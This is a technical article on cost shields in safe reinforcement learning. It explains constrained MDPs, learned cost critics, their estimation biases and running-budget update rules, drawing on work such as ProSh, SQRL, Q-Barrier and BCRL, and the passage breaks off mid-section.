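# Cost shields in safe reinforcement learning: blocking actions with a learned cost function and a running budget

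## Cost limits, value functions and shields: the background

A cost shield is a safety component for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Suppose a simulated robot must drive across a flat arena to a goal, and the designer allows it about five contacts with hazards per attempt. Before each movement, the shield compares a learned estimate of the contacts likely to follow with the number still allowed. If the estimate is too high, the shield makes the movement less likely or replaces it with a more careful one. Otherwise, the movement goes ahead. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) reports six tests of such a shield, one of which used a task of this kind with a cost limit of 5.

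### Rewards, costs and the constrained problem

At each time step, the robot is in a state, which here consists of its position, its speed and its distances to the goal and the hazards. It takes an action, such as turning or pushing forward, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, such as a point for getting closer to the goal. A policy is the rule that picks the actions, usually by giving each available action a probability and sampling from those probabilities. The setup is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

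Reinforcement learning algorithms evaluate a policy by its expected total reward over an episode. Most of them discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its value. Discounting keeps the total finite even if an episode never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A Q-function takes a state and an action and returns the expected discounted total reward from taking that action in that state and following a given policy afterwards. A program can use it to rank the actions in a state without simulating what follows each one.

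None of this has a place for the hazards. A designer could subtract something from the reward for each contact, but would then have to guess how much progress one contact is worth (Lagrangian methods adjust that exchange rate during training). A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the costs in a separate account. It adds a cost c(s, a) for every state s and action a, and a cost threshold d. Write J_R(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π from the start of an episode, and J_C(π) for its expected discounted cost:

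J_R(π) = E_π( Σ_t γ_r^t · r(s_t, a_t) )

J_C(π) = E_π( Σ_t γ_c^t · c(s_t, a_t) )

The problem is then to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The discount factors for reward and cost may differ. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note in *ProSh* that practitioners often set the cost factor higher, because meeting the constraint matters most. When the factors differ, the best policy may have to depend on the path so far as well as the current state. Discounting also changes what the threshold d means, because a contact late in the episode uses up less of it than an early one.

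Costs have Q-functions too, and the one that matters most for shields is the minimal cost-to-go, Q*_C. It gives the expected cost of taking an action now if every later action keeps cost as low as possible. With V*_C(s) for the smallest value of Q*_C(s, a) over the actions in state s, it satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q*_C(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ_c · E( V*_C(s′) )

where s′ is the next state. Suppose that driving straight on means one contact now and leaves the robot in a tight corner, from which even careful driving costs another 0.5 contacts on average. Without discounting, Q*_C for driving straight on is 1.5. The robot's present policy may well do worse than that, since it need not drive carefully afterwards. Q*_C measures what remains achievable after the action, which is the right quantity for a shield that can step in again later.

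### What a limit of five can mean

The CMDP limits an average. A policy that makes no contact in half the episodes and ten in the other half meets a limit of five exactly. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set this formulation beside several others, two of which recur throughout the work on shields. One is a limit on the probability of failure: the designer marks some states as unsafe and requires that

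P_π( the robot enters an unsafe state during the episode ) ≤ ξ

for a small number ξ such as 0.01. The other is a limit that must hold in every episode, or strictly speaking with probability one:

P_π( total cost ≤ d ) = 1.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, use an example to show how much a limit on average damage can differ from a limit on the damage in every episode. The agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If no episode may exceed five units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode has exactly five units. If only the expected damage must stay at or below five, the best policy they consider goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average reward and average damage are also five, but a sixth of its episodes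 have no damage, about a third have more than five units and roughly one in seven has more than ten. To meet the per-episode limit by going left exactly five times, the policy has to keep count, because the agent is in the same place before each move. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining damage allowance to the state.

Some of these limits imply others. If every episode costs at most d, so does the average episode. An average limit gives only weak control over single episodes. When costs cannot be negative and average five, up to one episode in ten can still cost 50 or more (Markov's inequality). An average limit can also bound the probability of failure. If each time step in an unsafe state costs one unit, without discounting, the probability of ever entering such a state cannot exceed the expected total cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026)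 builds on this kind of bound. For an episode with steps 0 to T, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each step in an unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each step in a safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this keeps the failure probability at or below δ. With discounting, it can exceed δ by at most an amount of order δT(1 − γ).

The bound can be very loose, though. A robot that has a 1 percent chance of sliding into an unsafe area and then spends 50 steps there has an expected cost of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01. A designer who wants the failure probability below 0.02 and enforces this by keeping the expected cost below 0.02 would reject this robot, even though it meets the requirement.

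An advantage of limiting average cost is that it allows calculated risk. *ProSh* opens with a two-action problem with a cost threshold of 0.5, where one action leads to a path that exceeds the threshold. The best permitted policy takes each action half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.5. A rule that blocks any action that could break the limit would exclude this policy. Whether allowing the risk is better depends on the application. Wachi and colleagues note that limits that must hold with probability one usually bring more safety and less reward. An average limit is a poor fit for a machine that cannot survive a single bad episode.

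### From logical specifications to learned costs

Shields come from formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical models of systems to prove properties of those systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought them into reinforcement learning. The shield in that paper combines a specification in temporal logic with a coarse model of how the environment can behave. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what must hold now, next or always.

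One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Up to 1 liter per second flows out, 1 to 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The tank must never overflow or run dry. They combined the rules and the model into a game of 602 states, in which the environment chooses the flow and the controller chooses the valve setting. They then computed the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The computation works backward from the forbidden states, repeatedly adding every state from which the environment can force the game into one already in the set, until there are none left to add. The shield permits exactly the actions that are sure to keep the game in the remaining states. In the tank, it blocks opening the valve above 93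 liters. A level of 94 is still within capacity, but it could reach 100 in the three seconds the valve must stay open, if 2 liters per second flow in and nothing flows out.

Such a shield gives an absolute guarantee if the model is right, but it treats a one-in-a-million accident like a likely one. If every action carries some small risk, it blocks them all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses probabilities. Its method learns how the other agents in an environment tend to move and builds an MDP with only the features that matter for safety. It then uses model checking, a systematic computation over the states of a model, to find the lowest probability of a violation achievable after each action. The shield permits an action if this probability, multiplied by a parameter δ between 0 and 1, is no larger than the safest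 action's probability. If δ = 0.5 and the safest action carries a 1 percent risk, the shield permits an action with a 2 percent risk but blocks one with a 3 percent risk. In the arcade game Pac-Man and in a warehouse with service robots, shielded learners had fewer safety violations and did better at the task than unshielded ones.

The smallest probability of violation equals the minimal cost-to-go when costs are undiscounted and the only cost is one unit, charged the first time the agent enters an unsafe state.

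But this shield does not account for the risks an agent has already taken, and those risks add up. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of four decisions. Each time, action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The probability of failure over the whole chain must not exceed 0.1. A shield that permits any action after which the agent could still keep its future risk within the limit will permit B at every step, because A is always available afterwards. A policy that takes B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

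*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) restored a strict guarantee by adding a "safety level" to the state. This level is the largest failure probability still allowed from that point on. Along with each action, the agent chooses a level for every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the smallest failure probability achievable from its state. In the chain of four decisions, the agent starts with a level of 0.1. If it takes B, the bad state has a level of 1 and a probability of 0.1, which uses up the entire 0.1. The other next state therefore gets a level of 0, and the agent cannot take B again.

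Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield, even one with memory, can both keep the failure probability within a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent to one of two places, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, under a limit of 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one place, either one, is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. Because the shield observes only the place where the agent has landed, it must block the fatal action in at least one place to prevent this, and so it also changes the safe policy that takes the fatal action only there.

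All these constructions need a model that specifies the transitions, or at least the safety-relevant ones. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle billions of states, which real applications may well exceed, and they stress that a shield offers no protection where its model wrongly marks a state as harmless. The robot among the hazards has continuous positions and sensor readings, and there may be no model of it at all. But running it produces a record of states, actions, costs and next states. A cost critic, Q_C, usually a neural network, can be fitted to this record using the recursion for Q*_C, without specifying the transition probabilities. Because Q_C is an estimate, any guarantee now depends on how large its error is.

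### Before or after the choice

In pre-shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, the shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. Some common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. In post-shielding, the policy chooses an action first, and the shield allows or replaces it. This works even with a trained policy that has no access to the shield, but it can disrupt learning if the algorithm credits the reward from the replacement action to the action the policy proposed.

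Pre-shields and post-shields are closely related, and Heck and colleagues show how to convert each into the other. The actions that a post-shield would leave unchanged form the list for a pre-shield, and a pre-shield becomes a post-shield if we add a rule for replacing actions that aren't on its list. Continuous motor commands can't be listed one by one, so for a robot that uses them it is more natural to check each proposed action, as a post-shield does. ProSh is a variant of this approach that adjusts the probabilities of the actions before one is drawn at random.

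### One pass through the loop

With a running budget x, an action a passes the test in state s if Q*_C(s, a) ≤ x. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which uses this test to learn from data recorded in advance, includes a short proof that at least one action passes in any state where V*_C(s) ≤ x, because the lowest Q*_C(s, a) over all actions equals V*_C(s). In practice, a basic cost shield uses the learned Q_C in place of Q*_C and follows these steps.

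1. **Observe the state and the budget.** The robot is in front of a gap between two hazards, and x = 2.
2. **Propose an action.** The policy proposes driving through the gap.
3. **Estimate the cost.** The cost critic returns 3.1 for the gap and 0.8 for a wide turn, the cheapest action it can find.
4. **Compare.** Since 3.1 is more than 2, the shield replaces the proposal with the wide turn, its backup action.
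5. **Execute.** The robot turns, brushes against a hazard all the same, and incurs a cost of 1.
6. **Update the budget.** The simplest rule subtracts the cost just paid, which leaves x = 1 for the next pass.

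## Learning the cost estimate

When the robot stood in front of the gap, the cost critic estimated 3.1 contacts for driving through it and 0.8 for the wide turn. These estimates depend on how the robot drives after the first movement, so whoever trains the critic has to choose which later behavior to base them on.

### Current policy or cheapest continuation

The simplest assumption is that the robot goes on following its current policy π. The cost-to-go of that policy obeys the recursion

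Q^π_C(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ_c · E( Q^π_C(s′, a′) ), with a′ drawn from π in s′.

The recursion for the minimal cost-to-go Q*_C is the same as the one for Q^π_C, except that it uses the next action with the lowest cost-to-go instead of averaging over the policy's actions. Q*_C is therefore never larger than Q^π_C, for any policy π.

Suppose the robot has a budget of 2 and could take a shortcut along a wall. The shortcut is free of hazards but ends in a tight bend. The current policy takes the bend at full speed and makes four contacts there on average, whereas driving slowly would average half a contact. The shortcut's on-policy cost-to-go is therefore 4, and its minimal cost-to-go is 0.5. A shield that uses the on-policy value blocks the shortcut because 4 exceeds 2, although it could have allowed the shortcut and slowed the robot down in the bend. A budget shield has to check whether any continuation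 fits the remaining budget x, and the test Q*_C(s, a) ≤ x determines this. An on-policy cost above x does not rule out such a continuation.

The two differ most early in training. A nearly random policy incurs high costs from nearly every state, so a shield built on its cost-to-go would reject nearly every action it proposed. The on-policy cost-to-go also changes with every policy update, while Q*_C depends only on the environment and its costs. *Beyond Hard Constraints* uses this independence in its method, Budget-Conditioned Reachability (BCRL), which trains the cost critic without using rewards. This breaks the loop in which the cost critic depends on the policy and the policy depends on both the reward critic and the cost critic.

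A shield that allows the shortcut because of the 0.5 must be able to make the robot drive slowly later. In practice it relies on a learned backup policy, which may be clumsier than the best possible one. The backup policy's cost-to-go is somewhat higher than Q*_C, but it is the more realistic estimate for the shield because it reflects what the robot can actually achieve.

### The training target

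Temporal-difference learning fits the critic to recorded transitions. For each record of a state s, an action a, a cost c and a next state s′, it computes a target

y = c + γ_c · min over a′ of Q̄_C(s′, a′)

and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q_C(s, a) and y. Q̄_C is the target network, a copy of the critic that follows it slowly, so that the targets do not jump with every adjustment. Since the average minimizes squared error, the critic approaches the expected value as transitions from the same situation accumulate.

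Suppose the robot drives through the gap after all, makes one contact and reaches a state where the lowest cost estimate for any action is 1.2. With γ_c = 0.995, the target is 1 + 0.995 × 1.2, or about 2.19. Moving the estimate for driving through the gap a tenth of the way toward this target lowers it from 3.1 to about 3.01.

The target contains one of the critic's own estimates, so errors spread backward from each state to the states that lead to it, and they accumulate. If something lowers every target by b, the estimates settle too low by b/(1 − γ_c). For γ_c = 0.995, the value in the ProSh experiments, that is 200 times b.

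When motor commands are continuous, the algorithm also can't compare every action to find the lowest cost estimate. Most methods instead train a second network, the backup actor, to output the action with the lowest estimate in each state, and use that action to compute the target.

### From failure probabilities to costs

The first safety critics of this kind estimated the probability of a failure. SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced, assumes that a robot's designer can recognize a catastrophe, such as a fall or a dropped object, but cannot specify in advance which movements lead to one. An indicator I(s) equals 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and a failure ends the episode. The critic satisfies

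Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E( Q_safe(s′, a′) ).

In each state, SQRL sets to zero the probability of every action whose estimate exceeds a fixed threshold ε, then rescales the rest. Learning what is dangerous requires some failures, so the robot first practices where failures do little harm, such as in simulation, and then uses the learned critic on the real task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation, a walking four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand. They found that SQRL had substantially fewer safety incidents on the new tasks than earlier methods and learned faster.

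The discount factor makes Q_safe smaller than the true probability of failure when the failure is some steps away. With γ_safe = 0.9, an action that leads to certain failure 30 steps later has a value of about 0.04, so it would pass a threshold of 0.1. The threshold also doesn't account for risks already taken, so small risks can add up, as they did in the chain of four decisions.

In SQRL, Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on fresh episodes in which the current critic already filters the policy's actions. They don't use the entire training record because it includes the reckless policies from early training. Those policies often follow a cautious action with dangerous ones, so a critic trained on their episodes would rate the cautious action as dangerous too. Because the fresh episodes are filtered, the critic's estimates refer to a shielded policy, and they usually fall between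 the unshielded policy's cost-to-go and the minimum achievable.

A critic for Q*_C avoids this problem. Its target uses the next action with the lowest estimated cost, regardless of what the robot did next in the recorded episode, so even reckless episodes provide valid data on where each movement leads. Later methods could therefore reuse old data freely.

Recovery RL kept SQRL's critic and added a second policy. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over when the critic's estimate of the risk is too high. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes this division as a way to learn safely without compromising task performance. Conservative Safety Critics, a method from the same period as Recovery RL, changed the critic's loss. The new loss still fits the usual target, but it also raises the estimated failure probability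 of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers the estimate for actions found in the data. An action that the robot has rarely tried therefore starts with a high estimated failure probability, which only experience can lower.

Sue and colleagues moved from estimating the risk of a particular policy to estimating the best achievable safety. Their filter learns an optimal safety value by ordinary Q-learning. This happens in parallel with the task policy but separately from it, so a designer can later swap in a different task policy. The filter keeps the task policy's action if the action's safety value exceeds a threshold and otherwise takes the action with the highest safety value.

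The difficult part was choosing the safety reward. A car doing 80 kilometers per hour one meter from the curb has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a crash, and the value function should separate such states from safe ones. A fixed crash penalty does this badly because discounting shrinks it. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 300 steps away keeps only 5 percent of its weight. Sue and colleagues give the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for each safe step, with higher rewards farther from danger, and a penalty of 1/(γ^t(1 − γ)) for entering the unsafe region at step t. The penalty grows just fast enough to cancel the discount, so it always outweighs the rewards from the safe steps before a crash, which total less than 1/(1 − γ) after discounting. Every doomed state therefore has a negative value and every safe state a positive one. In theory the right threshold is 0, but a learned value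 function is inexact, so they raise the threshold until the filter is cautious enough. They tested the result on two simulated control problems and a soft robotic limb.

This design suits a robot that must never enter the forbidden region, under deterministic dynamics. It cannot express a limit such as "five contacts are acceptable", which requires a critic that returns costs in the units of the budget. Errors in the critic's scale are then harder to correct. If all safety values are too high by the same amount, raising the threshold fully corrects the filter. But a running budget of 2 means two contacts, and an estimate of half the true cost will let the robot exceed the budget.

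### Why the estimates come out low

Estimation errors bias a cost critic downward because its target uses the lowest estimated cost among the next actions. If ten actions all truly cost 2 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest estimate will be about 1.23 on average. This bias carries over to the estimate for the preceding state, and the next minimum adds to it.

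Algorithms that maximize reward have the opposite problem: they select the actions with the highest estimates, which are mostly too high. TD3, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. This is prudent for rewards, since at worst the robot passes up something good. Doing the same for costs is harmful because the lower estimate is the more optimistic one. With errors of the size above, it is 0.28 below the true cost on average, even before the robot chooses among actions. The cautious choice for costs is the higher of the two estimates.

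ProSh is built on TD3, and its cost critic has two output heads, which give two estimates q₁ and q₂ for the backup actor's action in the next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues soften the minimum by mixing it with the mean:

y = c + γ_c · ( β · min(q₁, q₂) + (1 − β) · (q₁ + q₂)/2 ), with β = 0.75 in all six tasks.

If the heads return 2 and 3, their mean is 2.5, plain TD3 uses the minimum of 2, and ProSh uses a mixture of the two, 2.125. The mixture is therefore below the mean by a quarter less than the minimum is. The remaining gap can still matter over long horizons. If the heads differed by just 0.04 in every state, the mixture would be 0.015 below their mean at each step, which at γ_c = 0.995 adds up to about 3 units of cost, while the cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. An imperfect backup actor has the opposite effect, raising the targets because it misses some of the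 lowest-cost actions.

The direction of the bias also depends on whether Q_C estimates positive or negative costs, which the October 2025 version of *ProSh* leaves unclear. *ProSh* trains the backup actor with TD3's standard loss, −Q_C averaged over states. If Q_C estimates positive costs, minimizing this loss would push the actor toward the actions with the highest estimated cost. The loss would be correct if Q_C estimated negative costs, and taking the lower head would then overestimate cost. But the printed target adds the cost with a plus sign, so Q_C appears to estimate positive costs.

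### Data from the backup policy

ProSh also changes how the robot gathers data. A reward-seeking policy rarely takes the most careful actions, so the data contain few examples of the cost of driving carefully from the states it visits. With so few examples, the critic's estimates of the lowest achievable cost from those states rely largely on extrapolation.

ProSh therefore alternates between main episodes, in which the shielded main policy acts throughout, and hybrid episodes, in which the backup policy takes over partway through. At the start of each hybrid episode, the algorithm picks the switching step at random between zero and the average length of past episodes. The backup policy therefore starts from states all along the main policy's usual route. Every second episode was hybrid in four of the six tasks, and every third in the two goal-reaching tasks. If episodes are of similar length,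 the backup policy acts for about a quarter of all steps in the first four tasks and a sixth in the goal-reaching tasks.

That is a considerable share of the training time to spend on driving that earns little reward. But the data come from the region where the shield needs them, and collecting them is relatively safe because both policies operate within the shield's rules. The exception is the random noise that ProSh adds to the actions for exploration, which can make the robot take an action neither policy chose. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues account for this noise with a separate term in their bound on the expected cost.

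### Taking the highest of several estimates

Q-Barrier, the method of Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, estimates cost cautiously. It trains four cost critics. The training target uses the higher value from two critics drawn at random, and at decision time the shield uses the highest of all four estimates. An underestimate from one critic is therefore not enough for an action to pass as low-cost.

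Its target also averages over the policy's own next actions instead of using the lowest-cost action. The critics therefore estimate an on-policy cost-to-go, which further raises the estimate relative to Q*_C. The increase may be modest here because the underlying policy has already learned to keep within a budget, but it makes the shield stricter than the budget requires. Kwon and colleagues partly compensate at decision time by multiplying the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, before comparing it with the estimate.

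In SafeDarkRoom, a small grid world where the agent sees neither the goal nor the hazards, the average cost per episode was 1.24 with one critic, 1.36 with two and 0.92 with four. The average return was 0.77, 0.84 and 0.90 respectively. Four critics were clearly best, but two had a higher cost than one, so a larger ensemble did not always make the agent more cautious.

For the shield's reasoning to carry over from one step to the next, the estimate for the chosen action should be at least the immediate cost plus the lowest discounted estimate among the candidates at the next step. In a second check, Kwon and colleagues measured how often this recursive condition held, both with the average of the four critics and with their maximum.

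| Task | Average of the critics | Maximum of the critics |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom (grid world) | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Point (simple robot) | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Car (wheeled robot) | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Ant (four-legged runner) | 88.6% | 89.9% |

Taking the maximum of the critics' estimates helped in three tasks and hurt slightly in two, because it makes low estimates rarer but raises the estimates on both sides of the comparison. When the critics disagree more about the next state than about the present one, the amount to be covered grows faster than the estimate that should cover it, so the maximum cannot make the critic consistent.

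### Learning from a fixed record

BCRL can use only existing data. One of its applications is the Singapore Strait, where trial and error is not an option and ship tracking records cover about two years of traffic. The cost is 1 when a ship comes within 555 meters of another vessel.

Here the minimum over all actions is hazardous for a new reason. For a maneuver that no captain ever made in a given situation, the critic's output is a guess by the neural network. Some of these guesses will be very low, the minimum will select them, and no later experience will correct them. BCRL therefore considers only actions that occur in the data. It uses expectile regression, a version of least squares that weights errors differently depending on their direction. Next to the critic it trains a function V_C(s) with the loss

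|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s)

and the indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 both directions count equally, and V_C(s) becomes the average over the recorded actions, that is, the cost-to-go of whoever was steering. With a smaller τ, actions cheaper than V_C(s) pull harder than more expensive ones.

For example, suppose the record for a state contains three actions equally often, with costs-to-go of 1, 2 and 6, which average 3. With τ = 0.1, the lowest-cost action has nine times the weight of each of the others, and V_C(s) is about 1.55. With τ = 0.01, it is about 1.06. As τ shrinks, V_C(s) approaches the lowest cost-to-go in the data, without requiring an estimate for any action outside the data. The critic Q_C is then fitted to c + γ_c · V_C(s′) by ordinary least squares.

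The method uses two functions because the agent chooses its actions but not the states that follow. Ordinary least squares averages over the possible next states, while the asymmetric loss selects among actions. Applying the asymmetric loss directly to observed outcomes would treat low costs due to luck as if the agent could have brought them about, so the cost estimates would be too low.

With τ above zero, V_C(s) stays above the lowest cost among the recorded actions, and that cost may itself be higher than the best possible action's. For example, if no captain slowed down in a certain spot, the critic has no basis for rating slow sailing there as low-cost. Both effects make the shield cautious. Noise in Q_C has the opposite effect, which grows as τ shrinks because the loss then gives more weight to estimates that happen to be low. *Beyond Hard Constraints* allows any τ up to 0.5 for the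 cost critic and reports that the cost and reward expectile settings affect performance more than the method's remaining parameter, which controls how sharply the policy favors good actions.

### How a policy finds the errors

A shield can allow actions that exceed the budget even if its critic is right on average. Suppose a hundred different fast maneuvers would each cost 3, the budget is 2, and the critic's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 2 percent of the estimates will fall below 2, so the shield will allow two or three of these maneuvers, all of them over budget.

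A policy trained for reward will find actions whose costs the critic underestimates. Fast routes tend to be both rewarding and risky, and the shield blocks all of them except those with underestimated costs. The policy tries the remaining routes, earns more reward and repeats them. This requires no intent to evade the shield, because the same trial and error that finds good routes also finds the critic's errors. A critic's average error on its training data is therefore a poor measure of how safe the shield will be, so ProSh's guarantee uses the largest error Δ instead.

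If the critic keeps learning, it tends to correct underestimates, because the robot takes the underestimated route and the new records raise the estimate. The robot still incurs the actual cost once for each underestimate. But when a shield blocks an action because its estimated cost is too high, it also prevents the experience that would lower the estimate, so the robot may avoid a harmless route for good. Exploration noise and shields that only reduce an action's probability leave some chance of correction. If the critic is frozen or the record is fixed, neither kind of error gets corrected.

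A result in Q-Barrier may be an example of overestimation. In HalfCheetah, at about one in five decisions with budget left, no candidate action had a low enough cost estimate to pass. Increasing the number of candidates from one to sixteen raised the share of these decisions where at least one passed only from 78.5 to 79.5 percent. In the other three continuous tasks, that share was always above 97 percent. Kwon and colleagues connect the difference to the model they train alongside the critics, because the model's prediction errors were about five times as large in HalfCheetah as in any other task. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the agent had already entered states with no low-cost way out.

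### Rare costs and unfamiliar states

Expected cost is hardest to learn when accidents are rare but severe, which is also when it matters most. A maneuver that goes wrong once in a thousand tries on average, at a cost of 50 each time, has an expected cost of 0.05. After a thousand tries, there is still a 37 percent chance that nothing has gone wrong, in which case the estimate from the data would be zero. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, a fifth of the true value, the robot would need about 25,000 tries and would have about 25 accidents. Training several critics on the same thousand uneventful tries and taking the maximum of their estimates doesn't help, because they will all estimate zero.

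A better shield makes the shortage worse, because keeping the robot away from hazards leaves fewer and older records of what happens near them. Srinivasan and colleagues dealt with this by letting the robot fail during practice, which assumes that the practice environment has the same dangers. ProSh starts without such practice, so its estimates are worst early on, when it has the least data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest as future work a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy, so that the robot would start with a smaller budget and receive more as the estimates improve.

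A neural network still outputs a cost estimate in states unlike any in its training data, and the estimate alone does not show that it is a guess. Disagreement among several critics is a useful warning sign, because networks that start from different random weights often extrapolate differently. But the critics share their data and architecture, so they may agree on a wrong estimate.

### When the environment changes

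All these critics estimate costs for the environment that produced their data. If a robot's tires wear down or someone moves the hazards, those estimates may be wrong everywhere at once. A critic that keeps learning will adapt eventually, but slowly if it draws on a store of old transitions, as ProSh's does, because after a change it would fit a mix of data from the old and new environments. Until it adapts, the robot can incur costs that the critic fails to predict.

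The alternative is to train across varied conditions and have the shield infer the current ones from data. Minjae Kwon and Lu Feng, two of the researchers behind Q-Barrier, earlier worked with Tyler Ingebrand and Ufuk Topcu on an adaptive shield for robots whose hidden physical parameters, such as mass or friction, differ from one run to the next. The shield infers a numerical code for the dynamics from recent transitions and adds a conformal margin to its predictions. Conformal prediction makes this margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of past errors, such as 95 percent. The margin is less reliable the more future errors differ from past ones.

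Q-Barrier applies the same idea to the cost critic. It uses in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network with frozen parameters adapts to a new task by using the record of its earlier steps. An encoder condenses this record of states, actions, rewards and costs into a compact description, which the cost critics take as input. The record covers up to 2,000 steps in the two running tasks and up to 1,500 in the others. After a contact at a given place, the estimated cost of going there can rise in the next episode without any parameter changing.

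The description must retain the information relevant to cost, so Kwon and colleagues also train the encoder to predict the next description, the reward and the immediate cost. When they removed these prediction tasks in SafeDarkRoom, the average cost per episode nearly doubled, from 0.92 to 1.75, and the return fell from 0.90 to 0.77. The test was demanding because goals and hazards lay mostly near the center of the map in training and mostly near the edges in evaluation.

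The adaptation can fail when a run continues well past the length of the training records. In one comparison, Kwon and colleagues trained one version on records of only 300 steps, or about 10 episodes, and another on records of 1,500 steps. At episode 10, the 300-step version had a cost of 1.1, against 2.4 for the other. By episode 50, its cost had risen to 4.7, while the other's had fallen to 0.6. The 1,500-step version also got worse over time in the two robot navigation tasks, where 1,500 steps cover about 20 episodes. Between episodes 20 and 100, the simple robot's return dropped from 0.64 to 0.34 and its cost per episode rose from 1.7 to 11.5. The wheeled robot's return fell from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50. The input in these runs was limited to the most recent 1,500 steps, but this did not prevent the decline.

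## Keeping the running budget

The shield compares the cost critic's estimate with the running budget x, which was 2 when the shield rejected the gap between the hazards. The budget changes after every step, and the update rule determines whether a long series of actions that each passed the shield's test stays within the threshold d on average.

### Subtracting the cost

The obvious rule starts with x = d and subtracts each cost c as it occurs. With discounting, it also divides the remainder by γ_c:

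x′ = (x − c)/γ_c

Dividing the remaining budget by γ_c converts it to its value at the next step. The critic discounts costs relative to the robot's current step, so a contact at the next step counts as γ_c now and as 1 once the robot gets there. If γ_c = 0.9 and the robot makes one contact with a budget of 5, the remaining 4 becomes 4/0.9, or about 4.4, at the next step.

The right move in front of the gap may depend on whether the budget allows two more contacts or four, so the policy needs the remaining budget x as an input alongside the state s. The pair (s, x) is called the augmented state. A policy trained on augmented states can also work with several thresholds, because the designer only has to change the starting value of x.

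Without chance, subtraction works. The Bellman equation then reads Q*_C(s, a) = c + γ_c · V*_C(s′), with a single possible next state s′. If the action passed its test, Q*_C(s, a) ≤ x, and therefore

V*_C(s′) = (Q*_C(s, a) − c)/γ_c ≤ (x − c)/γ_c = x′.

The new budget covers the lowest-cost continuation, so at least one action will pass at the next step too. The budget never drops below zero, so the total discounted cost never exceeds d. *Beyond Hard Constraints* proves this and a converse, that every deterministic policy that meets the threshold passes all the tests, so the shield excludes none of them. The converse fails for randomized policies, like the best one in ProSh's two-action problem. Under a threshold of 0.5, the test blocks an action that costs 1 even if the policy would take it only half the time.

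Discounting makes an unspent budget grow over long episodes. With γ_c = 0.995, it doubles about every 138 steps. A robot that starts with a budget of 5 and makes no contact for 736 steps has a budget of 200, which allows one contact at every step from then on. This is correct for a discounted total, since contacts that late hardly count toward it. But a designer who wants a limit of five contacts per episode, whenever they happen, needs a discount factor of 1 or very close to it.

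### When chance decides the next state

Suppose there is no discounting and the budget is 0.5. A free action leads with equal probability to a bad state, where even the most careful driving will cost 1, or to a good state, where careful driving will cost nothing. The action's minimal cost-to-go is 0.5, so it passes. The robot has paid nothing yet, so subtraction leaves a budget of 0.5 in both states. In the bad state no action fits this budget, and the backup policy incurs the cost of 1 anyway. In the good state the policy may still spend 0.5. The expected cost can therefore reach

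0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

which is half as much again as the limit.

The free action had an even chance of incurring a cost of 1, so its expected cost of 0.5 already used up the whole budget. Costs are subtracted only when they occur, so the budget was still 0.5 in the good state, and the policy spent it a second time.

The error can recur at every step. In the chain of four decisions, suppose reaching the bad state has a cost of 1 and the budget starts at 0.1. Until the agent reaches the bad state, subtracting the observed cost leaves the budget at 0.1, so the shield allows action B every time, just as a shield without memory would.

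### Reserving the cheapest cost in every branch

A better rule must satisfy two conditions. The budget in each possible next state must be at least V*_C(s′), or no action will pass there. And if y is the budget assigned to the action, the immediate cost and the average next budget must fit into it:

c + γ_c · E( x′ ) ≤ y

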